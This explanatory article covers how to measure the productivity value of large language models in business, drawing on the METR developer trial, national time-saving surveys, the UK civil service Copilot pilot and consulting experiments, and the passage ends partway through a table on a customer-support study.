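# Measuring the economic value of large language models in business, and why productivity claims are hard to verify

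## What a productivity claim says and what it takes to check one

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can write, summarise, answer questions and produce code. In June 2026, 18% of British businesses with ten or more employees used LLMs, more than used any other kind of AI, according to the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS). Vendors sell LLMs largely by promising higher productivity. Vendors, consultants, companies and academics have published figures for the gain, ranging from a slowdown to a several-fold speed-up. Some of this variation is real, because a tool can help with one job and hinder another. Much of the rest arises because people measure different things against different baselines.

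One way LLMs reach the workplace is through chat assistants. An employee types a question or pastes in a draft, and decides when to use the assistant and what to do with the answer. Software companies also build LLM features into products that firms already own, so that an email program suggests a reply or a customer database writes up a phone call. People may use an LLM this way without choosing to, or without noticing.

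The remaining form is the agent, an LLM that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps with little human input. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines AI agents in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* (2026) as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy. It reserves "agentic AI" for several agents that work together over longer periods. A researcher can time a person with and without a chat assistant, but with an agent the person may only give an instruction and check the result, so it is less obvious whose hours to count.

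### Three things called value

A support team that answers more customers per hour produces more output. If better answers keep customers with the company, each answer is worth more. If the company ends the year with more money after paying for the tool, its profit has risen. People call all three "value", but one can rise without the others. Competition may force a firm to pass a real efficiency gain on to its customers as lower prices, which leaves its profit unchanged. A firm can also raise its profit by raising its prices, with no change in how anyone works.

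The standard definitions of productivity come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of its handbook of methods:

Labour productivity = real output ÷ hours worked

"Real" means that statisticians have removed the effect of price changes. The hours include paid coffee breaks and machine downtime but not holidays. Companies usually report revenue per employee, a cruder measure that rises when prices rise, when staff work longer weeks, or when the firm gives work to contractors who are not on its payroll. For the business sector as a whole, BLS uses value added, which is the value of what firms ship minus the energy, materials and services they bought to make it, so contracting work out inflates the figure much less.

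Total factor productivity = real output ÷ combined inputs (labour, capital and, in industry figures, energy, materials and bought-in services)

In a BLS example, Alice and Bob each finish a mile a day, but Bob has an excavator and produces five times as much per hour of labour. Total factor productivity counts the excavator as an input too, so it shows a smaller lead for Bob. An LLM is also an input, because somebody pays for it. If a team's output rises by 9% on unchanged hours, and the tool adds 4% to the team's combined inputs, labour productivity rises by 9% and total factor productivity by about 5%.

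Return on investment = (benefits − costs) ÷ costs

A tool can work exactly as its vendor promised and still lose money, so measuring its effect is not enough to establish its return. In the *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK Treasury's guidance on evaluating public programmes, an impact evaluation measures what difference a programme made, and a value-for-money evaluation then compares the benefits with the costs.

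Neither productivity ratio shows what caused a change. Output per hour also rises when workers become more skilled, when managers improve, when a firm grows large enough to spread its fixed costs, or when it buys more equipment. Growth in total factor productivity excludes the contribution of equipment, but it still includes all output growth that the measured inputs do not explain, whatever the source.

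### The number nobody can observe

Suppose a company gives one of its customer support teams an LLM assistant that drafts replies. The team closed 10 tickets per hour of work before it had the assistant and closes 12 three months later, so the manager reports a 20% gain. Over the same period, a similar team without the assistant went from 10 tickets an hour to 11, because the company published a new help page and staff can now answer many customers with a link.

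| | Tickets per hour before | Tickets per hour after |
|---|---|---|
| Team with the assistant | 10 | 12 |
| Similar team without it | 10 | 11 |

The manager needs to know how many tickets the first team would be closing today if the assistant had never arrived. Evaluators call this the counterfactual. The definition of impact in the World Bank's *Impact evaluation in practice*, a handbook for people who test development programmes, depends on it:

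Impact = outcome with the programme − outcome for the same people, at the same time, without it

Nobody can observe the last term, because one team cannot both have and lack the assistant in the same month, so evaluators have to estimate it. The manager in effect estimated it at 10 by assuming that nothing else changed. The second team gives a better estimate, 11. By that estimate, the assistant accounts for 12 − 11 = 1 ticket an hour, a gain of 1/11, or about 9%.

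Attribution means deciding how much of an observed change the AI tool caused. Here the assistant caused one of the two extra tickets and the help page caused the other. The manager's mistake is confounding, which means crediting the tool with the effect of something else that changed at the same time. A company that brings in AI may well reorganise teams or replace old software in the same year, so there is usually another possible cause.

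The mistake gets larger in a business case. Say the team works 30,000 hours a year at $33 an hour, and the assistant costs $60,000 a year, including training. With the assistant, the team closes 12 tickets an hour, or 360,000 a year. Without it, the same tickets would take about 32,700 hours at 11 an hour, or 36,000 hours at 10 an hour. The assistant therefore saves $90,000 in the first case and $198,000 in the second, for a return on investment of 50% or 230%. Both calculations assume that the company would otherwise have paid for the extra hours. If it would have let the queue grow instead, the benefit is a shorter wait for customers, and the accounts show only the $60,000 cost.

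Confounding can also hide a gain. If the company had shipped a faulty product update in those three months, tickets would have become harder and the second team might have slipped from 10 to 9. The assistant's effect would then be the difference between 12 and 9, a gain of a third, and the manager's 20% would be too low. The World Bank handbook gives the example of rice farmers whose yield rises from 1,000 to 1,100 kilograms per hectare after they get loans for fertiliser. If there was a drought in the second year, the loans raised the yield by more than 100 kilograms per hectare.

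This is why the UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation*, a guide to research designs for officials, ranks a before-and-after comparison with no second group lowest. Such a comparison is good enough only in the rare case where nothing else could plausibly explain the change. A few uses of LLMs may come close. If a job that took a week now takes an hour, a help page is an unlikely explanation. But ordinary causes could easily produce a gain of 9% or 20%. A long run of monthly figures helps somewhat, since it shows roughly how much the number varies on its own.

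Comparing two teams works only if their productivity would have changed similarly without the assistant, and the main evidence for that is that it changed similarly before. The comparison also removes only the effects of causes that reached both teams. If the vendor spent two days teaching the first team to sort its queue, the 9% includes the effect of that training.

### Who gets the tool, and the part played by chance

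Now suppose the company lets each support worker decide whether to use the assistant. Those who use it close 13 tickets an hour and those who don't close 10, an apparent gain of 30%. But the workers who choose to use it may be faster and keener, and would have closed 12 without it. In that case the assistant added one ticket, or about 8%. This error is called selection bias, and it arises because the people, tasks or firms studied differ from those left out. Selection bias can also hide a gain. If struggling staff are the ones who choose to use the assistant, they may close fewer tickets than everyone else even though it helps them a great deal.

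Analysts often try to fix the problem by adjusting for recorded differences, such as experience or job grade. In an invented example from the World Bank handbook, a government subsidizes health insurance for poor households and will extend the scheme only if it saves at least $9 per person a year. Households that signed up spend $13.90 a year less per person on health than households that did not. Adjusting for every household characteristic in the data reduces the gap to $9.40. Comparing the enrolled households with their own earlier spending gives a saving of about $6.60, so the government's decision depends on which comparison it uses. Adjustment also cannot account for differences that nobody recorded, such as motivation.

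A randomised trial avoids this problem by choosing at random which people or tasks get the AI tool. If 500 of 1,000 people are chosen this way and 40% of the 1,000 are women, roughly 40% of each half will be women. Each half will also have about the same share of motivated people, even though nobody measured motivation. Any later change, such as a new help page, reaches both halves alike, so a difference between them that is too large to be chance must come from the tool.

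Two things remain to check in any trial. The first is who took part, since a result from a single support centre is weak evidence about lawyers. The second is whether the figure describes everyone who received the tool or only those who used it. If three-quarters of the staff with access use the assistant, and each user handles one more ticket an hour, the average gain across all staff with access is 0.75 tickets an hour. A company about to buy licences for everyone probably wants the average across all staff.

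Chance affects the result as well. Suppose a trial has 40 support workers with the assistant and 40 without, and the averages come out at 12 and 11. Individuals vary; say the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 2.5 tickets in each group. A different draw of names would have produced a somewhat different gap. A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, given chance variation, and the usual 95% version is approximately:

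Gap ± 1.96 × 2.5 × √(2/40) = 1 ± 1.1 tickets per hour

As a percentage of 11, that interval runs from about −1% to 19%, so the trial is compatible with no gain and with a gain close to the manager's 20%. With 400 people in each group, the interval narrows to roughly 6% to 12%. The UK government guidance warns that small trials of small effects often miss a gain that exists. Such trials also sometimes find a gain that does not exist. A small trial with "no significant effect" therefore does not show that the tool does nothing. A narrow interval does not protect against confounding or selection bias, because it accounts only for chance.

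Much of what makes a productivity claim checkable has to be done before the tool is introduced. Suppose a company records tickets handled per hour for a year, then gives the assistant to one team at a time in random order. With little extra effort, it can compare the teams that have the assistant with those still waiting for it, which would be impossible if every team got it at once.

### Task, worker, firm, economy

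People measure gains from LLMs at four levels: a single task, everything one worker does, a whole firm, and the economy. An accurate figure for one level can still be a poor estimate for the next.

The 9% gain, from 11 tickets an hour to 12, cuts the time per ticket by a twelfth. If tickets fill only half of a support worker's day, that frees about 4% of the day, and the worker may spend it on less valuable work, so the speed gain overstates the gain in value. Another department may also keep the worker's gain from reaching the firm. Staff who close tickets faster send refund requests to the finance office faster, but if the finance office works at its old pace, customers wait as long as ever for refunds. A firm with a fixed number of tickets also gains financially only if it pays for fewer hours or finds other useful work for the time.

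Some gains to individual firms cancel out across the economy. If better support wins customers from a competitor, one firm's revenue rises and the other's falls, and the national total may hardly change. Other gains are left out of the headline figure. Statisticians estimate the output of government, households and many non-profit bodies mainly from what workers there earn, a method that tends to imply little or no productivity growth whatever the actual change. BLS therefore excludes those sectors from its business-sector figures, so an LLM that halved the paperwork in a tax office would not affect those figures.

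A gain can also be larger for a firm or the wider economy than it is for individual tasks. A customer who gets an answer in five minutes instead of an hour saves time that support teams' statistics don't record. A firm that rebuilds its whole support operation around the assistant may gain more than it would from faster replies alone, though that gain can take years to appear in its accounts.

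## How far people's own estimates of time saved can be trusted

The cheapest way to find out how much time an LLM saves is to ask the people who use it. Their answers are self-reports, meaning their own estimates of how much AI helped rather than timed or counted measures. The survey needs no comparison group or timing because respondents imagine how long the work would have taken without the LLM.

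METR, a non-profit research organisation that tests AI systems, asked technical workers in early 2026 how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. To answer well, a programmer would have to imagine the whole month without AI, including which tasks they would have attempted, which they would have dropped, and how long the rest would have taken. Surveys of the general workforce ask easier questions. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a quarterly data series on American workers by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, asks anyone who used generative AI at work in the past week how many extra hours the same work would have taken without it. Respondents pick a bracket, from less than one hour to more than four.

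Few people log how long a task took, so they estimate it from memory, which can be wrong. They also have to guess how long the task would have taken another way. People can also easily mistake effort for time. Correcting a draft is usually less tiring than writing one, so it can feel quicker even when it takes just as long.

People may also leave out the work the tool creates. For example, a report might take 60 minutes to write by hand. An LLM drafts it in one minute, but the writer spends 10 minutes on the prompt, 10 on a second attempt and 25 on checking and repairs, so the saving is 14 minutes. A writer who compares only the 60 minutes with the one-minute draft will remember a much larger saving.

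The wording of survey questions also distorts estimates, partly because the same gain can be expressed in different units. A tool that halves the time a task takes cuts time by 50%, makes the worker twice as fast and raises output per hour by 100%, so a hurried respondent can easily give one of these figures when the question asks for another.

These errors can also make the reported gain too small. A worker may not notice that an LLM was involved, or may forget that the work was better as well as quicker. The highest answer a survey offers may also be less than the time the worker saved.

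### METR's early-2025 trial

The best evidence on the size of the error comes from a randomised trial by METR that recorded people's estimates and their working hours on the same tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who regularly work on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. These developers knew their code very well, having spent an average of five years on their project and contributed an average of 1,500 changes to it. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

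Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and tried to keep each to two hours or less. For every job, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on that job. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in LLM, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other jobs, they could not use generative AI. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and they logged their time and usually recorded their screens.

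The developers finished 246 jobs, 136 of them with AI allowed. The jobs with AI allowed took 19% longer than the rest, and METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. After the study, the researchers asked each developer to sum up AI's effect on their speed as one number, where 2 meant twice as fast and 0.5 meant half as fast. The answers implied that AI had cut their time by 20%. The researchers had also described the trial to outside experts and offered them money for accurate forecasts, but the experts were less accurate than the developers.

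| Estimate | Change in time per job with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the jobs | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured in the trial | +19% (interval 2% to 39%) |

On these figures, a job that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, but the developer believed afterwards that it had taken 48.

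The measured figure comes from a regression:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a job took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is everything else that affected the time. The effect of AI on the time is e^β − 1. The equation needs the forecast because slightly harder jobs happened to land on the AI side, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106. Comparing average times directly gives a slowdown of 34%, and adjusting for difficulty reduces it to 19%. The adjustment is safe because the developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so the assignment could not have influenced them.

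Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. The researchers labelled what developers were doing in 74 usable recordings, in steps of about ten seconds. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent more of it prompting, waiting for the model (about 4%), and reviewing and cleaning up its output (about 9%). They were also idle somewhat more, and one spent the waiting time on Twitter. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, and a different developer lost at least an hour on an attempt he then threw away. Some said working with AI felt like less effort. This fits the idea that people overlook the time spent checking and confuse ease with speed, though the trial was not designed to show why the developers misjudged the time.

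Memory may also have affected the developers' estimates. METR held its exit interviews between one day and about six weeks after a developer's last job, so some developers were recalling work from a month earlier.

### Objections to the trial

The "measured" times in METR's study are themselves self-reported, because developers logged their own hours. But logging the time spent on a job you have just finished is much easier than guessing how long it would have taken under other conditions. Becker and colleagues also checked the logs against the length of the screen recordings. For jobs that had both, the slowdown was 24% by the logs and 25% by the recordings.

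The trial also had only 16 developers, which is a weak basis for any general figure. The interval only just excludes zero, and one alternative method, which accounts for chance in which developers took part, gives a somewhat wider interval. The size of the slowdown is therefore very uncertain. The evidence that developers misjudged the effect is stronger, because even if the true slowdown were only 2%, developers who believed they had saved 20% would be wrong by 22 percentage points.

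Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and many critics suspected that they did not know how to use the tools. Becker and colleagues answer that developers with prior Cursor experience were slowed down about as much as those without, and that developers did not visibly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. The data beyond 50 hours came from a single developer, who was faster with AI. After publication, a second developer reported also having more than 100 hours of prior experience, and including that person's tasks lowers the estimated gain for this group from about 25% to about zero. Two developers are too few to settle whether long practice helps.

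Others objected that hourly pay gave the developers no reason to hurry. The researchers had considered a bonus per finished job but rejected it because it would have tempted developers to split jobs up or lower their standards. They expect that hourly pay made little difference. To produce this result, it would also have to slow people down more on AI jobs than on the others, and it is hard to see why it would.

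The selection of tasks and participants may also have skewed the trial. One participant said afterwards that they had held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and developers told the researchers that the tasks in the trial were ordinary but on the small side. Heavy users of AI may have declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Becker and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out. If the trial did miss such people and tasks, it understates how much AI could help programmers in general.

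AI may also have led developers to do more on each task. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, although the difference could be due to chance. If the extra code was useful, part of the measured slowdown came from doing more work. However, developers who said AI had made their tasks bigger were slowed down less than those who said it had not.

After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. They may have mistakenly believed it made them faster, or they may have thought more pleasant work was worth being slightly slower. Neither a survey of time saved nor a timed trial would measure how pleasant the work was.

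The last objection is that the result is dated, and METR agrees. The developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, with models that Anthropic and others have since replaced. Becker and colleagues said their result does not show that AI fails to speed up most programmers, or that later tools would fail to help the ones they studied. METR now thinks developers are probably faster with AI than they were then, but it could not determine by how much from its follow-up trial, because too many people were unwilling to work without AI.

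The 19% slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools, used by experts on code they knew very well. Nobody has shown whether people still misjudge their time savings as badly. An error of that size would matter less if the true gains have grown. If people overestimate their savings by 40 percentage points, someone who reports that AI cut their task time by 80% has still saved 40%, but someone who reports a 20% saving has lost time.

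### Technical workers in 2026

METR used self-reports again in a survey from February to April 2026, with more carefully worded questions. It had 349 respondents in technical jobs. Academics and PhD students were the largest group, with 129 people, ahead of software engineers (87), researchers (71) and founders or managers (48). Half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

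The survey's main innovation was to separate speed gain from value gain, which people tend to confuse. Speed gain is how many times faster AI makes a given set of tasks, and value gain is how many times more valuable it makes everything a person produces in a given time. The median reported speed gain was 3x. METR asked about value gain in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

METR had expected speed gains to come out higher than gains in value, and gives an example of how this can happen. A researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and the other 36 hours on ordinary work at the usual pace. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the researcher can truthfully claim a speed gain of 3.9x. If the website wasn't much needed, the week's work was worth little more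 than a week's work without AI.

The same people, asked about the same work, gave estimates as different as 1.4x and 2x (a 40% gain and a 100% gain), depending on which of three value questions they were answering. The first asked how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI. The second asked how many copies of yourself, without AI, your team would have to hire to replace you. METR expected the second to produce larger numbers, because people working in parallel get in each other's way, but it found no clear sign of this. The third asked about a fraction of value, and its answers should have matched those to the first after a simple conversion, but they did not.

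The sample has problems too. METR found most respondents through GitHub (a site where programmers share code), university and conference directories, the social network X and its own contacts. About 2% of the people it emailed replied. It paid roughly 70% of participants, on average $200. People with strong views on AI may be more likely to answer a long questionnaire about it, so the medians can't be generalized to all technical workers.

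METR's own staff reported the lowest value gains of any subgroup. They may know more about the gap between perceived and measured gains and correct for it, or they may have read so much about it that they overcorrect. Their work may also suit AI less. METR weakly favours the first explanation. If either of the first two is right, a person's estimate can shift because of what they have read, with no change in how they work.

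METR also looked closely at the seven respondents who gave at least two value estimates of 10x or more, and none of their cases clearly held up as a tenfold gain in value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. Two more made claims that did not match METR's sense of what agents can do. One did seem to have agents producing an impressive quantity of work, though METR thought this was better described as more output than as more value. The remaining two gave too little detail to judge. The check was informal, and METR says it left much room for the researchers' own bias.

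The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for one month, which is consistent with large gains. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because employers, not workers, receive most of the tools' value, and partly because it had to use an AI model's guesses for people's salaries.

Anthropic has surveyed its own staff about productivity and reported results in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. According to METR, the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, and the one for Claude Mythos polled 130 people on Slack. With fewer than 20 respondents, two or three people answering differently on another day can change the result.

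METR's larger complaint is about the question being answered. It suspects that Anthropic's staff estimate how long their current tasks would have taken without AI, so the website that was hardly needed counts for its full 120 hours. It would prefer companies to ask about value, use larger samples, and survey managers or productivity researchers, who may be more detached. That might help, but managers, like executives who report gains for a whole firm, would still have to imagine what would have happened without AI. Anthropic's employees may also be biased because they work for the company that sells the tool. They probably use it more skilfully than most people, so a high figure from them could be accurate and still be a poor guide to anyone else's gains.

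The typical answer in METR's survey, about 2x, matches the one Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6. This agreement suggests that the surveys measure people's estimates consistently, but it is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because programmers in both surveys may overlook the same time spent checking the model's output.

### From a weekly question to a national figure

Bick, Blandin and Deming avoid some of these problems because their survey is nationally representative. Every quarter they question American adults aged 18 to 64 and count non-users as saving no time. In the second quarter of 2026, generative AI saved 2.17% of all hours worked by employed adults, up from 1.41% in the last quarter of 2024. For a 40-hour week, that is about 52 minutes per worker, averaged over users and non-users.

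In *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), Bick, Blandin and Deming calculated that users of generative AI had saved 5.4% of their working hours in the previous week, which suggested a 1.1% rise in productivity for the entire workforce. The second number is smaller mainly because most workers were not using the tools. Headlines that quote the 5.4% without limiting it to users overstate the national effect about fivefold.

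In the same survey, people used generative AI in 6.3% of work hours in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They believe that the work done in those 6.3 hours out of every 100 would have taken about 8.5 hours without AI. That is a gain of roughly a third in each hour of use, and nobody has timed it. If these workers misjudged as badly as METR's developers did in 2025, the same work would have taken only 5.3 hours without AI, and the national saving of 2.2% would become a loss of 1%. There is no particular reason to think that office workers summarising emails misjudge like expert programmers working on old code, but the survey can't rule it out.

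Other features of the survey push the figure down. People who use an LLM without realising it are counted as non-users who saved no time. The top bracket is also open-ended, and many people fall into it. In November 2024, 20.5% of those who had used generative AI that week said it had saved them four hours or more, according to the think tank ITIF's summary of the results, *Frequent Generative AI Users Report Saving Hours Weekly at Work* (2025). If some of them saved ten hours, the total depends heavily on the number the researchers assign to that bracket.

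### Minutes saved in the British civil service

From October to December 2024 the UK government gave 20,000 officials in twelve organisations a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an LLM assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, which would add up to 13 days over a working year.

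The figure comes from a survey towards the end of the trial. The 7,115 respondents chose a range for their average daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" up to "more than an hour". Analysts took the middle of each range but counted the top one as 60 minutes, which understates the average because anyone who saved two hours a day was recorded as saving one. But the survey probably overstates the average saving across all licence holders, because only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, whereas about 20% of licence holders were inactive in any given month. If the inactive fifth saved nothing and everyone else saved as much as the respondents, the average per licence would be about 21 minutes. The trial had no comparison group, so the accuracy of both numbers depends on how well officials estimated their own savings.

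The Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve organisations, examined its own 1,000 licences more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. Recording tasks in the same week relies less on memory, but the time without Copilot is still a guess.

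The department then asked two questions that most surveys leave out, whether people had used what Copilot produced and whether they would have done the task at all without it. If the answer to either was no, the evaluators counted all the time spent on the task as lost, which had a large effect on the averages. Suppose an official spent an hour on a set of images and guessed that making them by hand would have taken two. If nobody used the images, the evaluators would count a loss of one hour instead of a saving of one hour.

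| Task | Hours saved per task, as reported | Hours saved after both adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The rule is strict, because an official who used Copilot to do something new and worthwhile also counts as having lost time. The correct figure for such tasks lies somewhere between the two columns, depending on what the new work was worth. But a survey that measures only minutes saved puts all these tasks in the left-hand column.

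The evaluators also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. Another analyst, who didn't know who had used it, marked the results. People with Copilot summarised reports in under 13 minutes, against almost 42 without, and got better marks. They also made slides faster, in about 11 minutes against 18, but the slides averaged 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, against 5 without Copilot. In Excel they were slower, taking 25 minutes against 20 and a half, and did worse work. Emails took almost the same time with or without Copilot.

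The department was too generous in concluding that these sessions broadly matched the diaries and that bias had therefore had little effect on the reported savings. In the diaries, data analysis was one of the bigger time-savers even after adjustment, but in the sessions Copilot made Excel analysis slower. With two or three people per group, neither the match on summaries nor the mismatch on Excel proves much, and the department itself advises caution with the results.

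The evaluation found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive, and colleagues without licences had not noticed an improvement in those who had them. But productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation, which collected little data on it, so these results don't show that productivity stayed the same. The department also warns against comparing its results with those of other departments in the trial, because each chose its own methods.

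The pilot's usage data help in judging a claim such as 26 minutes saved a day. Microsoft's dashboard showed an average of 72 Copilot actions per user over 63 working days, a little more than one a day. To save 26 minutes a day at that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes. Summarising a long meeting might save that much, but polishing an email will not. Any organisation with the same dashboard can make this calculation before relying on its own survey.

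### What the estimates are good for

*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, lists the divergence between self-reports and independent measurements among six patterns that explain why productivity findings disagree. Subtracting a fixed amount from every survey result would not reliably correct for this divergence, because part of it may reflect real progress in the tools. METR warns that surveys and experiments are hard to compare because most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and most of the relevant surveys from 2025 or later, when the tools were much better.

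Self-reports are more useful for ranking jobs than for measuring time saved, and METR's trial provides some of the evidence. The developers' forecasts of how long jobs would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, at about 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also knew roughly which jobs suited AI, but misjudged the break-even point. AI did not slow them down on the jobs where they forecast the largest savings, and the slowdown grew steadily as the forecast saving shrank.

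The same reasoning supports comparisons between groups. In the first quarter of 2025, American workers in business and financial occupations reported saving 1.5% of their hours, compared with 1.6% for all workers. A year later, Bick and colleagues recorded 3.2% for workers in these occupations and 2.2% for all workers. Unless workers in these occupations became much worse at estimating than everyone else, AI became more useful to them over that year, or they used it more.

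Measuring a trend requires a similar assumption, that the error stays about the same size from one survey to the next. That is plausible over a few quarters with identical questions, but less so over several years, as the tools, the users and the public conversation about AI change. METR asked its 2026 respondents to estimate their value gain at three dates, and the median answers were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5x for March 2027. The upward direction is believable, but respondents gave the March 2025 figure from memory a year later, when they had grown used to better tools and may have judged the old ones by comparison.

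Questions about where people use AI are safer still. People may misremember what they did, but they don't have to estimate how long it would have taken without AI. Of the 1,424 uses in the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, 234 were for transcribing or summarising meetings and 14 for scheduling. A company deciding which teams to train, or which licences to cancel, can learn much of what it needs from answers like these.

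Self-reports cannot establish how large a gain is or, when the gain is moderate, whether there is one at all. People who report a 20% saving in a survey may have saved that much or, on METR's evidence from 2025, may have lost time. METR still considers questionnaires promising if researchers choose the questions carefully and combine them with studies of how people actually spend their time. An employer can do a modest version of this by timing a random sample of tasks, with and without the tool, in the same weeks as its survey to check how far off the survey answers are.

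## What experiments on tasks and jobs have found

In an experiment, researchers measure people working without AI instead of relying on workers' guesses about how they would do without it. The two main kinds are laboratory and field experiments. In a laboratory experiment, researchers write a task, recruit people to do it, and let a randomly chosen group use AI. Everyone does the same work, so the researchers can time it and have graders mark it without knowing who had help. In a field experiment, employees do their normal jobs, but the company gives only some of them the tool. It may assign licences by lottery, or it may introduce the tool gradually, in a staggered rollout, so that researchers can compare staff who have it with staff who are still waiting.

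Laboratory experiments give more precise measurements than field experiments, but they study artificial jobs rather than real ones. METR's early-2025 trial fell in between, because developers did real work but were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each task. Most trials randomise people rather than tasks.

### Writing and consulting tasks

In 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang published one of the first laboratory experiments. They gave about 450 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases, and let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT. That group took 40% less time, and graders scored its texts 18% higher. Weaker writers gained the most, according to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas, 2026), a review of the research that Imas keeps updating. GitHub used the same design, with a single programming task, to test its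 own coding assistant, and that trial is the source of a much-quoted 55% figure.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment from 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Each consultant first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4 (OpenAI's best model at the time), or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write prompts. The researchers and senior BCG staff wrote one set of tasks that GPT-4 could do well and another that it would get wrong unless a person guided it.

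In the first set, 385 consultants invented a shoe for a neglected market and answered up to 18 questions about launching it. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 gave useful answers to these questions from simple prompts. Consultants with GPT-4 answered 12.2% more questions and worked 25.1% faster than those without it. Graders scored their answers about 5.8 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.4 for the other group.

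The other 373 consultants had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The right answer depended on details in the interview notes, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed. GPT-4 gave the wrong answer when a user just pasted in the instructions and the files.

| Brand task | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting guide |
|---|---|---|---|
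| Consultants with the correct answer | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Graders' average score for coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the brand task, GPT-4 made consultants work faster but make more mistakes, even though graders found their advice more coherent. A researcher who measured only time would have reported a saving of 18% to 30%. The prompting guide had improved answers to the shoe questions but did not help here. The group that had it did worst, although the gap between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance.

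The researchers designed the brand task so that GPT-4 would fail it, so the result shows that such tasks exist and that good consultants don't always spot them, but not that they are common. The 25% gain likewise applies to questions that the researchers chose because GPT-4 handled them well. Consultants do both kinds of work in an ordinary week, but nobody measured the proportions. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and a current model might solve the brand task without help.

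Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, measured how much newer models speed up work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, most of them recruited through the research site Prolific, did tasks from their profession that took about 26 minutes on average. They were randomly assigned to work without AI or with one of 13 models. Tasks took about 8% less time for each year later that a model was released. At that rate, a task that takes 25 minutes with one model would take about 19.5 minutes with a model released three years later. The 8% estimate is uncertain, since it only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

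The gain was smaller for tasks that Merali calls agentic, which need several steps in other software, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it to someone. Time on these tasks fell by 4.8% per model year, which was not distinguishable from zero in this sample, while time on analytical tasks, such as interpreting a statistical test, fell by 10.7%. But the participants had only a chat window, and the models could not operate the other software. The result therefore applies to chat assistants, and an agent that can open the spreadsheet itself might do much better.

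Merali also reports that AI raised earnings per minute by 81%, or by 146% with bonuses included. The second figure depends on the pay scheme. Participants earned $15 for each finished task and another $15 if it was graded at least 5 out of 7, so a smaller bonus would have produced a smaller measured productivity gain from identical work.

On the analytical tasks, people using the strongest models earned an average grade of about 4.35 out of 7, no more than people using weak ones, although the strongest models scored above 6 working alone. Merali concludes that people improved mediocre drafts and made excellent ones worse. If so, a trial of people using AI may understate what the AI could do in a process that relied on people less.

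### Tools in real jobs

The best-known workplace study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024), followed 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large business software company. Of these, 1,636 received an AI assistant, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. The assistant was built on OpenAI's early model GPT-3, and it suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Its developer had tuned it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best workers. Two trainers ran all the introductory sessions, so members of the same team started at different times.

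Managers chose who went first, and the workers who received the assistant were already more productive than those who never did. The apparent gain shrinks as the comparison becomes fairer:

| Comparison | Gain in chats resolved per hour |
|---|---|
| Workers with the assistant against workers who never had it (2.5 and 1.7) | 47% |
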